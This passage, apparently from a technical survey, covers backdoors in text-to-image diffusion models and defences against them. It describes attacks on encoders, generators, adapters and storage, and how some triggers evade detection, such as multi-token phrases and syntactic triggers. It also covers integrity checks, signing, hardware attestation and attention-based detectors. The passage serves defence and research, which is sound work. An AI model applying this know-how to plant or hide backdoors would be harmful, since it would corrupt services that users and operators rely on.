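| Text encoder | Under two minutes of training in the fastest attacks | A subject, style or action that the generator can draw | The embedding differs from a clean encoder's | Every model that uses the same encoder |
| Image generator | Hours of training, or 400 pictures in someone else's data | Anything from a slight bias to a preset picture | The embedding is correct | One model and those derived from it |
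| LoRA or ControlNet | Training a small file and persuading people to use it | Similar to the generator | The file looks like any other adapter | Every request that loads it, often on several related models |
| Noise and guidance | Write access, with no training | Layout, or how closely the picture follows the prompt | All model files are intact | Every request in the affected process |
| Decoder | Replacing one file | Any pixels, but no knowledge of the prompt | Frequent changes are obvious | Every model that uses the same decoder |
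| Filter and storage | Write access, with no training | Blocking or release, or any pixels | The delivered file differs from the generated one | Every model behind the service |

The encoder is the weakest point for an attacker who can only supply files and wants to change what a word means across many services. Many models share the same encoder, and tampering with it requires neither images nor long training. However, one backdoor may not work equally well in every model, because some combine several encoders.

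Success rates vary too much between tests to be a good basis for choosing between the encoder and the generator. Li and colleagues found that the generator attack EvilEdit succeeded far less often than TWIST, but Lyu and colleagues found that EvilEdit succeeded 98.3% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Interfering after the encoder gives an attacker more exact control over the image. An attacker who tampers with the encoder can prompt for a logo but cannot set its position to the pixel. BadT2I can place a chosen patch at a preset position without changing the rest of the picture, and anyone with write access to the stored image can do the same with an image editor.

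Encoder attacks are easier to expose than some later ones. An operator can send the same prompt to a trusted copy of the encoder and compare the embeddings. This comparison can't detect an altered generator, which receives the correct embedding and may change only a small detail of the image, such as adding a red tie. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) reports that tampering with an encoder distorts the meaning of prompts even when they contain no trigger. Earlier studies found almost no loss of image quality on such prompts, so standard quality scores may not detect this damage.

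An attacker who already controls the serving process has little reason to modify the encoder, because changing the embedding, the guidance weight or the finished file is quicker. Services built on a single multimodal model may have no separate encoder to attack.

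## Verifying that the right encoder is running

A message authentication code can prove that an embedding came from the operator's encoder, but not that the encoder is the right one. The operator can verify the encoder by checking its files, testing its output and obtaining hardware evidence of what a machine is running.

### Pinned versions and hashes

A download command that specifies only the model repository fetches whatever the repository holds that day, so an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can replace the encoder for everyone who downloads it afterwards. An operator can avoid this by pinning the download to one fixed version, but still relies on the hosting site, and on any mirror in between, to deliver the files that belong to that version.

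An operator can use a cryptographic hash to check whether an encoder file has changed. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same value. If the operator has recorded the hash of a genuine encoder, a copy with a single altered weight will fail the comparison. A matching hash proves only that the file is the same as when the operator recorded the hash, so an encoder that already had a backdoor at that point will still pass.

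Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured how much time hashing adds to a model download. On a 140 GB download, computing the hash as the data arrived added less than 0.1%. Computing it afterwards added 53%, because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again. On a 14 GB download, computing it afterwards added 7%. FLUX.2's encoder is about 48 GB, which is between these two sizes.

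The check covers the file only at the moment of hashing. Kliukovkin points out that other software with access to the same storage could alter the file before the model server reads it. If only the server program restarts, it may reload the stored copy without a new check. Making the storage read-only for everything except the downloader reduces this risk but doesn't protect the weights in memory.

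### What a signature adds

To use a hash, the operator needs a trustworthy source for the expected value, such as a digital signature from the publisher. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) argues that signing is most useful when files pass through mirrors, company proxies or other sites that host copies, because the original site's security does not protect those copies.

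An encoder consists of several files, all of which need protection. The OpenSSF Model Signing format, from an industry group for open-source security, signs a list of the files and their hashes. One signature can therefore cover the weights, configuration and tokeniser together (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025).

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes deployments that sign the weights but leave templates and metadata open to change. The operator should sign all three in one bundle, along with the pipeline code and its settings, such as FLUX.2's choice of encoder layers.

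A signature identifies who approved a file but does not show that the file is harmless. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a computer-vision package. The first malicious versions came out of the project's own release process and carried valid signed statements of their origin. The attackers uploaded later versions with a stolen password token, and those had no such statements. The statements helped investigators tell the two groups apart, but checking them would not have alerted a user to the first group.

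A signature also remains valid after the publisher withdraws a faulty encoder, so an attacker who controls the storage can put the old version back and it will pass the signature check. Kliukovkin recommends checking the model's name and version as well as the signer.

By 2026, it was more common for publishers to sign models than for operators to check the signatures. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, that signs each model at upload with the uploader's identity and records the event in a public log. Someone who uploads a backdoored encoder under their own name would still get a valid signature, but could no longer pass the encoder off as another publisher's.

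In July 2026, Kliukovkin found that operators still had to set up signature checks by hand when a service downloads a model. He has proposed automatic checks for KServe, a widely used platform for running models. The service would refuse to start if a check failed for any reason. A missing signature would count as a failure, because otherwise an attacker could avoid the check by deleting the signature.

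### Data-only formats and compressed encoders

Older model files often use pickle, which can run code as the file loads. Loading a safetensors file runs no code from it, because the file contains only a header listing each tensor's name, data type, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The format doesn't protect against malicious code in separate program files in the same repository, or against a backdoor in the weights.

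To save memory, an operator may compress the encoder by storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which would shrink FLUX.2's encoder to roughly 12 GB. The compressed file has a different hash, so the developer's signature on the original does not cover it. The compressed version often comes from a third party, who could add a backdoor and sign the result.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models in the GGUF format on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about how the publisher made the files for someone else to reproduce them exactly. In a closer test of four repositories, they could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published information. After adding two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision used for each table of weights, they reproduced seven of eight files byte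 for byte on standard x86 processors.

An operator can avoid the problem by compressing the signed original and recording the hash of the result. Accepting a file that is only close to the expected one is riskier. Liu and Tsai found that random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among normal differences between computers, and their statistical test missed a targeted edit.

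| Check | What it proves | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | The operator requested one fixed release | False files from a compromised site or mirror |
| Hash | The files match the ones on record | A backdoor that was already there |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key approved the files | A backdoored file from that signer, or an old version |
| Data-only format | Loading the weights runs no code from the file | A backdoor in the weights |
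| Exact reproduction of a compressed file | The file came from the stated original | A backdoor in the original |

### Comparing embeddings with known values

An operator can also test the encoder's output. On a trusted machine, the operator runs the genuine encoder on a fixed set of prompts and stores the embeddings. The live service later encodes the same prompts, and a program compares the results. If Eᵢ is the stored embedding for prompt i and Fᵢ is the live one, the relative error is

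rᵢ = ‖Fᵢ − Eᵢ‖ / ‖Eᵢ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the embedding, treated as one long vector. The encoder passes if no error exceeds a chosen tolerance.

Cosine similarity alone would be a weaker test because it ignores vector length. An embedding scaled to 1.5 times its original length has a cosine similarity of 1 to the original but a relative error of 0.5.

This test can reveal changes that a file hash misses. A swapped vocabulary entry, the wrong choice of layers and a patch to the weights in memory all affect the output. If the program reads the embedding where the image generator receives it, the test also covers any code inserted between the two models.

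The test needs a tolerance because computers round numbers, which makes the result depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different GPUs and batch sizes can change the order of addition, and the small errors then pass through dozens of layers.

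Numerical precision also affects the comparison. A single rounding can change a number by up to about 0.05% in float16 and about 0.4% in bfloat16, both 16-bit formats. The operator should therefore measure the normal variation by running the genuine encoder on every GPU type, precision and batch size that the service uses. If these runs differ by at most 0.6%, for example, a tolerance of 1% leaves some margin. A compressed encoder needs its own stored embeddings, because comparing its output with the full-precision encoder's would require a much looser tolerance.

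### Why a rare trigger escapes

Backdoor training keeps the embeddings of ordinary prompts close to those the original encoder produces, so a fixed set of test prompts will clearly expose the backdoor only if it includes the trigger.

The CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens. At 10,000 short prompts per second, an operator could test every token in about five seconds, which should expose an everyday trigger such as "dog" in the TWIST attack. Testing every ordered pair would take nearly three days, and testing every sequence of three would take about 380 years. An attacker can therefore evade this search by using a short phrase as the trigger.

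An intruder who controls the encoder's software could also recognise the test prompts and return the correct embeddings only for them. To make this harder, the operator can use new prompts for each test and send them through the same queue as customers' requests.

### Looking for damage around the backdoor

A backdoor may be detectable without its trigger if planting it also changes the output for related prompts. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* tests this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the Rickrolling method to link a trigger to a style or an object. In one case, the trigger "6" turned pictures black and white. Given a trigger-free prompt for a black-and-white picture, the tampered model sometimes produced a colour one.

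The study measures the change in each prompt's embedding with a semantic drift score:

SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_tampered(x))

A score of 0 means the two encoders' embeddings point in the same direction. The researchers made 120 related prompts by combining 20 subjects with six descriptions of the target style, such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo". They compared these with 120 control prompts that used neutral words such as "photo". None of the prompts contained the trigger.

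Average drift was 9.43 times as high for the related prompts as for the controls when the hidden target was a black-and-white photo. The ratio was 3.17 for a blurry photo and only 1.50 for a dog.

The proposed explanation is that training can keep both the backdoor loss and the utility loss low and still displace the prompts around the target, even though the target itself barely moves. If Δf(x) is the displacement of prompt x, x₀ is the target and δ is a small difference in meaning, then approximately

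Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + J · δ

J describes how quickly the displacement changes with meaning. In a one-dimensional example with no displacement at the target and J = 0.3, a prompt 0.1 away from the target would be displaced by 0.03. The researchers measured this sensitivity to be higher around the target style than around unrelated prompts.

They also checked whether the drift affected the pictures. For each prompt, they generated one picture with each encoder from the same starting noise, and used an untampered CLIP model to score how well each matched the prompt. The measure is

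Δs(x) = s(x, tampered picture) − s(x, clean picture)

For prompts about black-and-white photos, the score fell by as much as 0.10, or about a third. The difference from the control prompts was statistically significant (t = −3.61, p < 0.001). Such a loss would barely change an average over everyday captions. If 10 of 10,000 prompts were for black-and-white photos and each score fell by 0.10, the average would fall by only 0.0001.

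The results for the dog backdoor are much weaker, with no significant difference between related and control prompts (p = 0.83). There is little evidence for the study's claim that losses were greater among the worst-affected related prompts. At the worst 5% mark, related prompts lost 0.0261 and controls lost 0.0229, and at the worst 1% mark, the controls lost slightly more. A backdoor that swaps one object for another could therefore pass this audit.

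The researchers also tested textual inversion, which gives a new placeholder word its own vector and leaves the encoder's other weights unchanged. It barely affected ordinary prompts. They did not test the direct weight edits that TWIST makes.

Using the method as an audit requires a clean version of the same encoder. If the two files are expected to be identical, the operator should compare hashes instead. The drift score is more useful for a legitimately modified encoder, such as one trained further to produce better pictures. The operator could write 120 prompts for each of 1,000 styles and subjects, encode them with both versions, and look for any style or subject whose embeddings have moved unusually far. But legitimate retraining also moves embeddings, most of all for the subjects it is meant to improve. The study diagnoses known attacks and does not offer a threshold that separates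 harmful drift from harmless drift.

### Attestation, step by step

File checks and reference tests depend on the operator's own software to report the results correctly. Attestation gives an outsider stronger evidence because the hardware signs a statement about the running software. An image service that runs on GPUs could use it.

1. The server starts the service in a confidential virtual machine, using processor features such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and records a hash, called a measurement, of the software that starts in it.
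2. The virtual machine opens an encrypted connection to the GPU and requests a signed report on the GPU's firmware and security settings. It compares the report with values that NVIDIA publishes.
3. The measured software hashes the encoder's files before it loads them and adds the result to the record.
4. A customer's program sends a new random number, so that the operator cannot answer with an old report.
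5. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements, the random number and a public key that belongs to the virtual machine.
6. The customer's program checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker and that the measurements have the expected values. It then uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection and sends the prompt.

The record in the third step grows by the rule

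M_new = H(M_old ‖ H(file))

where H is the hash function and ‖ means concatenation. Each value depends on everything before it, so software that loads later can add to the record but cannot erase an earlier entry.

The third step is essential because the GPU's report describes the GPU, not the models it runs. Without a measurement of the encoder's files, attestation would prove that a known program was running on a genuine chip, but not which encoder it had loaded. The record should also include the tokeniser, settings, image generator and adapters.

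The customer also needs to know which measurements to expect. If the operator keeps its software secret, the customer can't tell from a hash what the software does. The operator can publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles it gets the same file. Liu and Tsai note that more than 96% of Debian Linux packages are now reproducible. Or an auditor the customer trusts can inspect the code in private and publish the hash.

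Attestation can also control who receives a secret key. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, from September 2026, describes a system that gives a server access to confidential weights only after the server proves that it runs approved software. An image service could protect the key that authenticates embeddings in the same way, so a machine with a replaced encoder would never receive it. The technology is still new. The system uses an open standard from the company OPAQUE, and Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

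### Overheads and known breaks

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured the overhead of the protected mode when running language models. It was less than 7% for most typical requests and almost zero for large models and long texts. Most of the overhead came from encrypting data as it moved between the processor and the GPU, not from computation on the GPU.

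An image service that keeps its models in GPU memory might see a similarly small slowdown, since the embedding and the finished picture it has to encrypt are small. At 7%, a ten-second job would take 0.7 seconds longer. A service that constantly loads and unloads models would slow down more because it has to encrypt gigabytes of weights each time.

Researchers have broken the protection in several ways. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. The memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same value, and the team used these repetitions to extract secret attestation keys. An attacker with such a key can sign a false report that looks genuine. The team showed that this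 also undermines NVIDIA's GPU protection, because the GPU relies on the processor's virtual machine.

Researchers at the German institute CISPA disclosed StackWarp in January 2026. The attack lets someone who controls the host's software interfere with a program inside a virtual machine protected by AMD SEV-SNP, without physical access to the machine. AMD has issued updates. Attestation reports include the processor's firmware version, so customers' programs should reject reports from machines without the fix.

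The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the server, so resellers, other customers and most intruders cannot carry it out. The operator and its data-centre staff have that access, so the protection is weakest against the people a distrustful user most wants to check.

### Which earlier attacks attestation stops

| Attack | Effect of attestation |
|---|---|
| Replacing the encoder, tokeniser or layer settings | Reveals the change if the measurement covers these files |
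| Adding code that shifts the embedding | Reveals the added code if the system measures all code before running it |
| Publishing an encoder with a backdoor | None, because the report correctly identifies the backdoored file |
| Exploiting a flaw in the running server | Little, because the measurement describes the software as it loaded |
| Altering embeddings between two machines | Prevents it if both machines attest and encrypt the connection |
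| Rewriting prompts in a reseller's app | Prevents it only if encryption runs from the user's own device to the attested machine |
| Planting a logo in a shared cache | None, because the genuine software reuses the planted entry |

Attestation complements the other checks. It can prove that a service runs a particular encoder, but someone still has to establish that this encoder is safe.

### When the operator is the attacker

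Huang and colleagues describe a hypothetical operator who returns normal pictures to most customers and subtly biased ones to certain IP addresses. In their example, people in rich countries get more cheerful pictures and people in developing countries get gloomier ones. This would need little more than their embedding shift and a rule for choosing whom to apply it to. The operator could keep the genuine encoder, pass its own reference tests and show auditors an unaltered service.

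Outsiders can compare accounts. Two people from different groups send the same prompts, and a judge who doesn't know which picture came from which account chooses the gloomier one in each pair. Without manipulation, each account should be chosen about half the time. If the targeted account's picture is gloomier with probability q, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n = ((0.98 + 0.84 · √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5))²

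for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the bias. A strong bias with q = 0.75 takes about 30 pairs, and a weaker one with q = 0.6 takes about 195.

If the service lets customers set the seed for the starting noise, using the same seed on both accounts should produce nearly identical pictures, so even a slight change of expression stands out.

A difference between accounts does not prove bad intent, because the operator may be testing a new model on some customers, rewriting prompts differently by language or following local law. The testers should also compare two accounts from the same group to measure normal variation. If the operator chooses targets by their history instead of their location, it may not target newly created test accounts, so the testers need real customers' accounts. Comparing accounts will not reveal a bias that affects all of them equally.

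A user can also demand attestation, but must verify it for each connection, because the operator could otherwise run an attested service for auditors and a different one for its targets. The attested measurement must cover any list of targeted customers as well as the code, or harmless-looking software could load the list later. The operator should publish the approved measurements in a public log, so that a special version for one group would either appear in the log or fail verification.

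Moving part of the work to the user's device offers limited protection. *ObCLIP* (Wu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which SDXL started with the wrong prompt and switched to the right one partway through. SDXL produced the intended picture only when it used the right prompt for more than 80% of the steps. In these 25-step runs, a device would have to take over before the fifth step to correct the picture, so it would do most of the computation. The ObCLIP method hides sensitive details of a prompt from the operator but assumes that the operator follows the protocol.

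### Identifying a hidden encoder through the API

An outsider may be able to find out, without the operator's help, which public encoder a service uses. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that uses texts that look meaningless but that one particular encoder represents much like a real phrase.

The tester starts with a list of candidate encoders and 20 short phrases, each an adjective and a noun. For each candidate f and phrase x, a search program looks for 32-character strings z that minimise

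‖f(z) − f(x)‖²

The search produces 20 strings per phrase, and the tester submits the phrases and strings to the service. If the service uses the candidate encoder, a string should produce pictures similar to those from its phrase. With a different encoder, the string is more likely to be gibberish. The candidate's score is the average similarity between the two sets of pictures, measured with a CLIP image encoder.

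Fu and colleagues tested four versions of Stable Diffusion with six candidate encoders and identified the right one each time.

| Model | Score of the correct encoder | Scores of the other five | z-score of the correct encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.2 | 0.47 | 0.39–0.42 | 1.95 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.45 | 0.37–0.39 | 1.98 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (base) | 0.50 | 0.37–0.41 | 1.91 |
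| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.51 | 0.37–0.43 | 1.91 |

The z-score measures how many standard deviations a candidate is above the candidates' average. The method identifies an encoder only if its z-score is the only one above 1.7. With six candidates, the highest possible z-score is 5/√6, or 2.04, so the correct encoders came close to the maximum.

When the researchers removed the correct encoder from the list, the method named none of the others. This offers only limited reassurance, because the highest possible z-score with five candidates is 4/√5, or 1.79. A wrong encoder could pass the threshold of 1.7 only if its score were almost completely separate from the rest.

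Finding the strings cost at most $370 per candidate at commercial prices for encoder access. The tester also has to pay for pictures. At four per string, testing six candidates requires 9,600 pictures, plus those for the original phrases. The current version of the paper leaves out the text-to-image tests and covers only vision encoders. Fu and colleagues identified the right vision encoder in 16 of 18 image-classification services.

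The text-to-image tests used open models with one encoder each. Fu and colleagues suggest that combining several encoders could defeat the method, and many later models already combine them. A service that rewrites prompts or rejects gibberish could also block the method, even if the operator is honest.

The method is only a limited check on a dishonest operator. It could expose a service that claims to use one public encoder but runs another. It would probably identify a backdoored copy of CLIP as CLIP, because the copy behaves normally without the trigger. An operator who shifts embeddings only for chosen users would also pass if the tester is not one of them. The method can also help an attacker, who needs a copy of the service's encoder to search for short strings that disrupt its pictures.

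## Checking each embedding before the image is generated

Reference-prompt tests and attestation give an operator evidence about which encoder is running, but they don't check the embedding used to generate a particular customer's image. An attacker may alter only that embedding, so an operator can add checks that run on individual requests.

### Where a check belongs

A check should read the data that the image generator will use, just before use. If the encoder's server checks an embedding and then sends it on, an intruder on the connection can change it, and the generator will use a version that nobody checked. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. The best place for the check is the generator's server, after the software has verified the message authentication code and run any pipeline code that could edit the embedding. The check should also cover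 the pooled vector and the embedding of the empty text.

The generator reads the embedding again at every step, so a single check before the first step misses any later change. To detect later changes, the software can hash the embedding when it passes the check, then hash it again before each later step and compare the results. Hashing at one gigabyte per second adds about 8 milliseconds to a 50-step run with Stable Diffusion 2.1's 158 kB embedding and about 0.8 seconds with FLUX.2's 15.7 MB embedding. To reduce this delay, an operator might hash only before the first step and after the last, but that would miss an intruder who changes the embedding and restores the original before the final hash.

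Some checks need the prompt as well as the embedding. The front end should send the prompt over a separate authenticated connection, because otherwise whoever altered the embedding could also supply a prompt that matches it.

### Encoding the prompt a second time

The most direct check is to encode the prompt again with a trusted copy of the same encoder and compare the two embeddings. The operator verifies the trusted copy's files by hash and runs it in a process that the first encoder's software cannot access. A different encoder would not work, because its embeddings could not be compared directly with the first one's.

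The extra computation is small. A rough rule for transformer networks is that each pass takes two operations per weight for each token. With P for the number of weights and n for the number of tokens, encoding costs this share of a full generation:

(P_encoder · n_text) / (P_generator · (n_text + n_image) · steps)

FLUX.2's encoder has 24 billion weights and its generator 32 billion. A prompt fills up to 512 positions, and a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 4,096 more. For 50 steps, the share is

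(24 · 512) / (32 · 4,608 · 50) = 0.17%

If the encoder and generator were the same size and the model took only 4 steps, the share would be 2.8%. The extra memory is a bigger burden than the extra computation, since a second copy of FLUX.2's encoder needs another 48 GB. However, one trusted copy can serve many generators because encoding is much faster than generation.

The comparison catches different manipulations depending on the measure used. The table shows how several changes affect an embedding row of length 1. The table's first row uses the FameBias weights and assumes that the two original vectors are perpendicular. The second assumes a cosine of 0.6 between the two words' embedding rows.

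| Change to the row | Cosine with the trusted row | Length | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blending it with a public figure | 0.20 | 1.53 | 166% |
| Swapping it for another word's row of the same length | 0.60 | 1.00 | 89% |
| Shifting it sideways by a tenth of its length | 0.995 | 1.005 | 10% |
| Stretching it by half | 1.00 | 1.50 | 50% |
| None, because both encoders contain the same backdoor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

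Rejecting any cosine below 0.99 catches the first two changes. Rejecting any length more than 5% off catches the first and the fourth. Rejecting any relative error above 1% catches the first four, provided that normal differences between GPUs stay below that limit.

The software should compare the embeddings row by row. If all 77 rows have length 1 and an attacker blends one of them with the embedding of a public figure, the cosine similarity for the whole table is 0.98, and the table's overall length changes by less than 1%. The relative error for the whole table is 19%, which reveals the change but not which word was altered.

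An operator who can't run a second encoder could record the normal range of row lengths and reject anything outside it. This would catch a stretched or blended row only until the attacker learned to rescale it to a normal length.

Comparing the two encoders' outputs is useful even if the operator trusts the second encoder enough to generate images from its output alone, because a mismatch reveals that someone is interfering. It also lets the operator re-encode only a random sample of requests. If the operator checks 1% of requests, it has a 95% chance of catching an attacker who alters 300 of them at least once, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05, but only a 1% chance of catching one who alters a single request from one customer.

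The embeddings will still match if a reseller changed the prompt before it reached the operator, if the publisher's own file contained a backdoor, or if the fault is in the generator. The figures above come from arithmetic, and none of the detector studies described below tested re-encoding against these attacks.

### Rewording the prompt so that triggers fail

Backdoors in the original encoder file need a different defence. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes textual perturbation, which changes each prompt slightly before encoding so that any trigger in it no longer works. This method does not inspect the embedding.

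The software first uses a dictionary to replace look-alike letters with ordinary Latin ones. It may then swap words for synonyms or translate some of them, so that "white cat" becomes "white gato". Finally, it deletes, inserts or swaps a few characters, which turns "beautiful car" into "beautful car". The encoder still places the misspelled phrase near other phrases about cars. These changes work because a backdoor moves the trigger's embedding towards the attacker's target but may leave the embeddings of similar spellings unchanged.

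Chew and colleagues tested the defence on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against three attacks. Rickrolling alters the encoder, and VillanDiffusion, as used in this test, alters the generator. The third attack uses textual inversion to make a phrase stand for a few chosen pictures, in this case of chow chow dogs. They used a CLIP model to check whether each generated picture showed the target.

| Attack and trigger | Success without defence | Success with defence | FID without defence | FID with defence |
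|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, two look-alike letters | 100% | 0% | 41.36 | 31.25 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% | 28.92 | 22.73 |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | 100% | 30% | 38.67 | 26.12 |
| Textual inversion, "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 37.97 | 31.13 |
| Textual inversion, "[V]" | 100% | 0% | 41.85 | 31.07 |

FID does not measure whether each picture shows what its prompt describes, so the lower scores after misspelling the prompts may not mean that the pictures improved. The team also measured FID on captions from a collection of faces, where a garbled word may matter little. They chose different settings for each attack, which an operator who doesn't know the attack cannot do.

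Later results are less favourable. In *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025), most of the same researchers repeated the test against EvilEdit, with the trigger "mb pen". The attack still succeeded 63% of the time according to CLIP and 32% according to GPT-4o. The FID was 85.11, compared with 12.05 for the undefended model. They attribute this loss of image quality to character edits that change the meaning, such as "cat" to "car" or "pen" to "pan". *Trigger without Trace* (2025) also describes the loss of quality on harmless prompts as large.

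Replacing a prompt's words with synonyms is not enough to stop a backdoor. In the EvilEdit test, replacing every word left the attack's success rate at 100%. In another example, the trigger "beautiful cat" produced a zebra, and so did "pretty neko". Words close in meaning to the trigger can evidently activate a backdoor too.

PEPPER, the team's newer method, has a language model describe the same scene using words that differ in meaning but refer to things that look similar, so "latte" might become "beige beverage". The language model also adds harmless details, because a longer prompt leaves less of the generator's attention for the trigger. If attention were spread evenly, a one-token trigger's share would fall from a fifth in a five-token prompt to a twentieth in a 20-token prompt.

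PEPPER reduced the success rate of the "mb pen" attack to 1% or less, with an FID of 37.95. Against Rickrolling in long prompts, it lowered the success rate from 50–67% to zero, while the FID rose from 23.38 to 31.76. But VillanDiffusion's "latte coffee" attack still succeeded 81% of the time in long prompts and every time in short ones. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave similar results.

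This protection makes the picture less faithful to the customer's prompt. In one published example, PEPPER turned "a photo of beautiful car" into a description of a "stunning metallic chariot". The service also has to call a language model for every prompt, and that model is another component to protect.

Rewording the prompt has little effect on changes made after encoding. It could disable FameBias code triggered by the word "chef" if the new prompt omits that word, but code that adds a gloomy direction to every embedding would work as before.

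### Looking for abnormal attention

Other detectors examine how the generator responds to the unaltered prompt. They use cross-attention maps, which show where each token influences the unfinished picture. For a normal prompt, the map for "dog" covers the dog and the map for "bench" covers the bench. When a trigger controls the picture, the maps tend to become alike. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this assimilation and presents two ways to detect it.

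The simpler one averages each token's map over all the steps and measures how far the maps M⁽ⁱ⁾ lie from their mean M̄:

F = (1/L) · Σ ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖

L is the number of tokens. For example, if an image has only two regions and three tokens have the maps (0.8, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5), the mean map is (0.5, 0.5). The maps' distances from the mean are 0.42, 0.42 and 0, so F, the average distance, is 0.28. If a trigger made all three maps (0.6, 0.4), F would be 0. On real maps, T2IShield flags a prompt when F is below 2.5. The second method compares the maps in more detail, using their covariance, and needs examples of backdoored prompts for training.

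The tests used 3,000 triggered and 3,000 normal prompts. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of triggers found, and reaches 100% only if both are perfect. The simpler method scored 95.0% on Rickrolling and 78.0% on VillanDiffusion. The second method averaged 88.9% across the two attacks.

The calculations added 9 and 36 milliseconds to a 14-second generation, or 0.06% and 0.25%. But both methods need the maps from all 50 steps, so a service using them can only withhold an image after generating it.

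T2IShield can also find the trigger by generating images from each half of the prompt and keeping the half that still produces the suspicious content. It repeats this until one token remains. The search takes about 39 seconds per prompt, so it suits an investigation better than a live service.

### Newer attention detectors

The four T2IShield researchers went on to develop both IBA, a backdoor that gives such detectors less to find, and a new detector. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, look at how attention changes from step to step. They found that the map of the end marker, which summarises the prompt, normally changes faster than the other tokens' maps. In triggered prompts it tends to change more slowly. The simpler version of their method, DAA, adds up the difference over a few early steps:

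D = Σ over steps (change in the end marker's map − average change in the other maps)

A low D indicates a trigger. A second version, DAA-S, also models how the maps influence one another.

DAA needs only the first five or six steps, so it can stop a generation early. On an RTX 4090, its two versions took 0.32 and 0.41 seconds to reach a decision, compared with 3.2 seconds for T2IShield. Generating a normal picture requires those first steps anyway, so the simple version adds less than a millisecond and DAA-S adds 39 milliseconds.

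The team tested five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with different triggers for training and testing. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Attack | T2IShield, simpler method | DAA-S |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| VillanDiffusion | 80.0% | 96.5% |
| EvilEdit | 7.8% | 74.8% |
| BadT2I | 22.2% | 60.5% |
| IBA | 0.7% | 66.7% |

IBA alters the encoder and uses sentence structure as its trigger, so no single word stands out. For example, "The child drew on big paper at table" is harmless, but "The child at table drew on big paper" activates the backdoor.

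T2IShield scored 0.7% on IBA partly because of where its threshold was set. The AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a detector ranks a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%, and T2IShield reached 94% on IBA. It could therefore tell the two kinds of prompt apart, but the threshold that suited older attacks was wrong for this one. An operator facing an unknown attack has the same difficulty choosing a threshold.

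Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, provoke a reaction from the model. Their detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores S by a factor λ before the softmax:

R_λ = softmax(λS) · V

SET measures how far R_λ moves from its ordinary result at λ = 1, using five values of λ from 0.2 to 20 over the first five steps. It learns the usual range of these shifts from 1,000 normal prompts and flags any prompt that falls outside it. Averaged over five attacks, SET had an AUC of 95.1%, against 86.0% for the next best detector. At its own threshold, its accuracy was 65% on EvilEdit and IBA, where guessing gives about 50%. If each value of λ needs its own run, SET adds 25 passes through the generator, or half the computation for a 50-step image.

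The most recent of these detectors also learns only from normal prompts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, train a small network to predict how a generation will proceed. They condense the attention maps, the latent and the predicted noise at each step into a list of d numbers, r_t. The network predicts the next list, r̂, and the error is

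E_t = (1/d) · ‖r_{t+1} − r̂_{t+1}‖²

The detector, NDDL, averages this error over short runs of steps and takes the highest average as the prompt's score. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 1,000 normal and 1,000 triggered prompts per attack, its accuracy was between 96.8% and 99.0%. Against the Rickrolling attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer transformer model, its accuracy was 91.2%. NDDL worked best in the middle of generation, from step 16 to step 30, so it saves less computation than DAA when it rejects a prompt.

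NDDL can also find the trigger without knowledge of the attack. It replaces each word in turn with words such as "the" or "of" and notes which replacement lowers the score. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it identified 98.8% of single-token triggers exactly and 89.2% of whole-sentence triggers.

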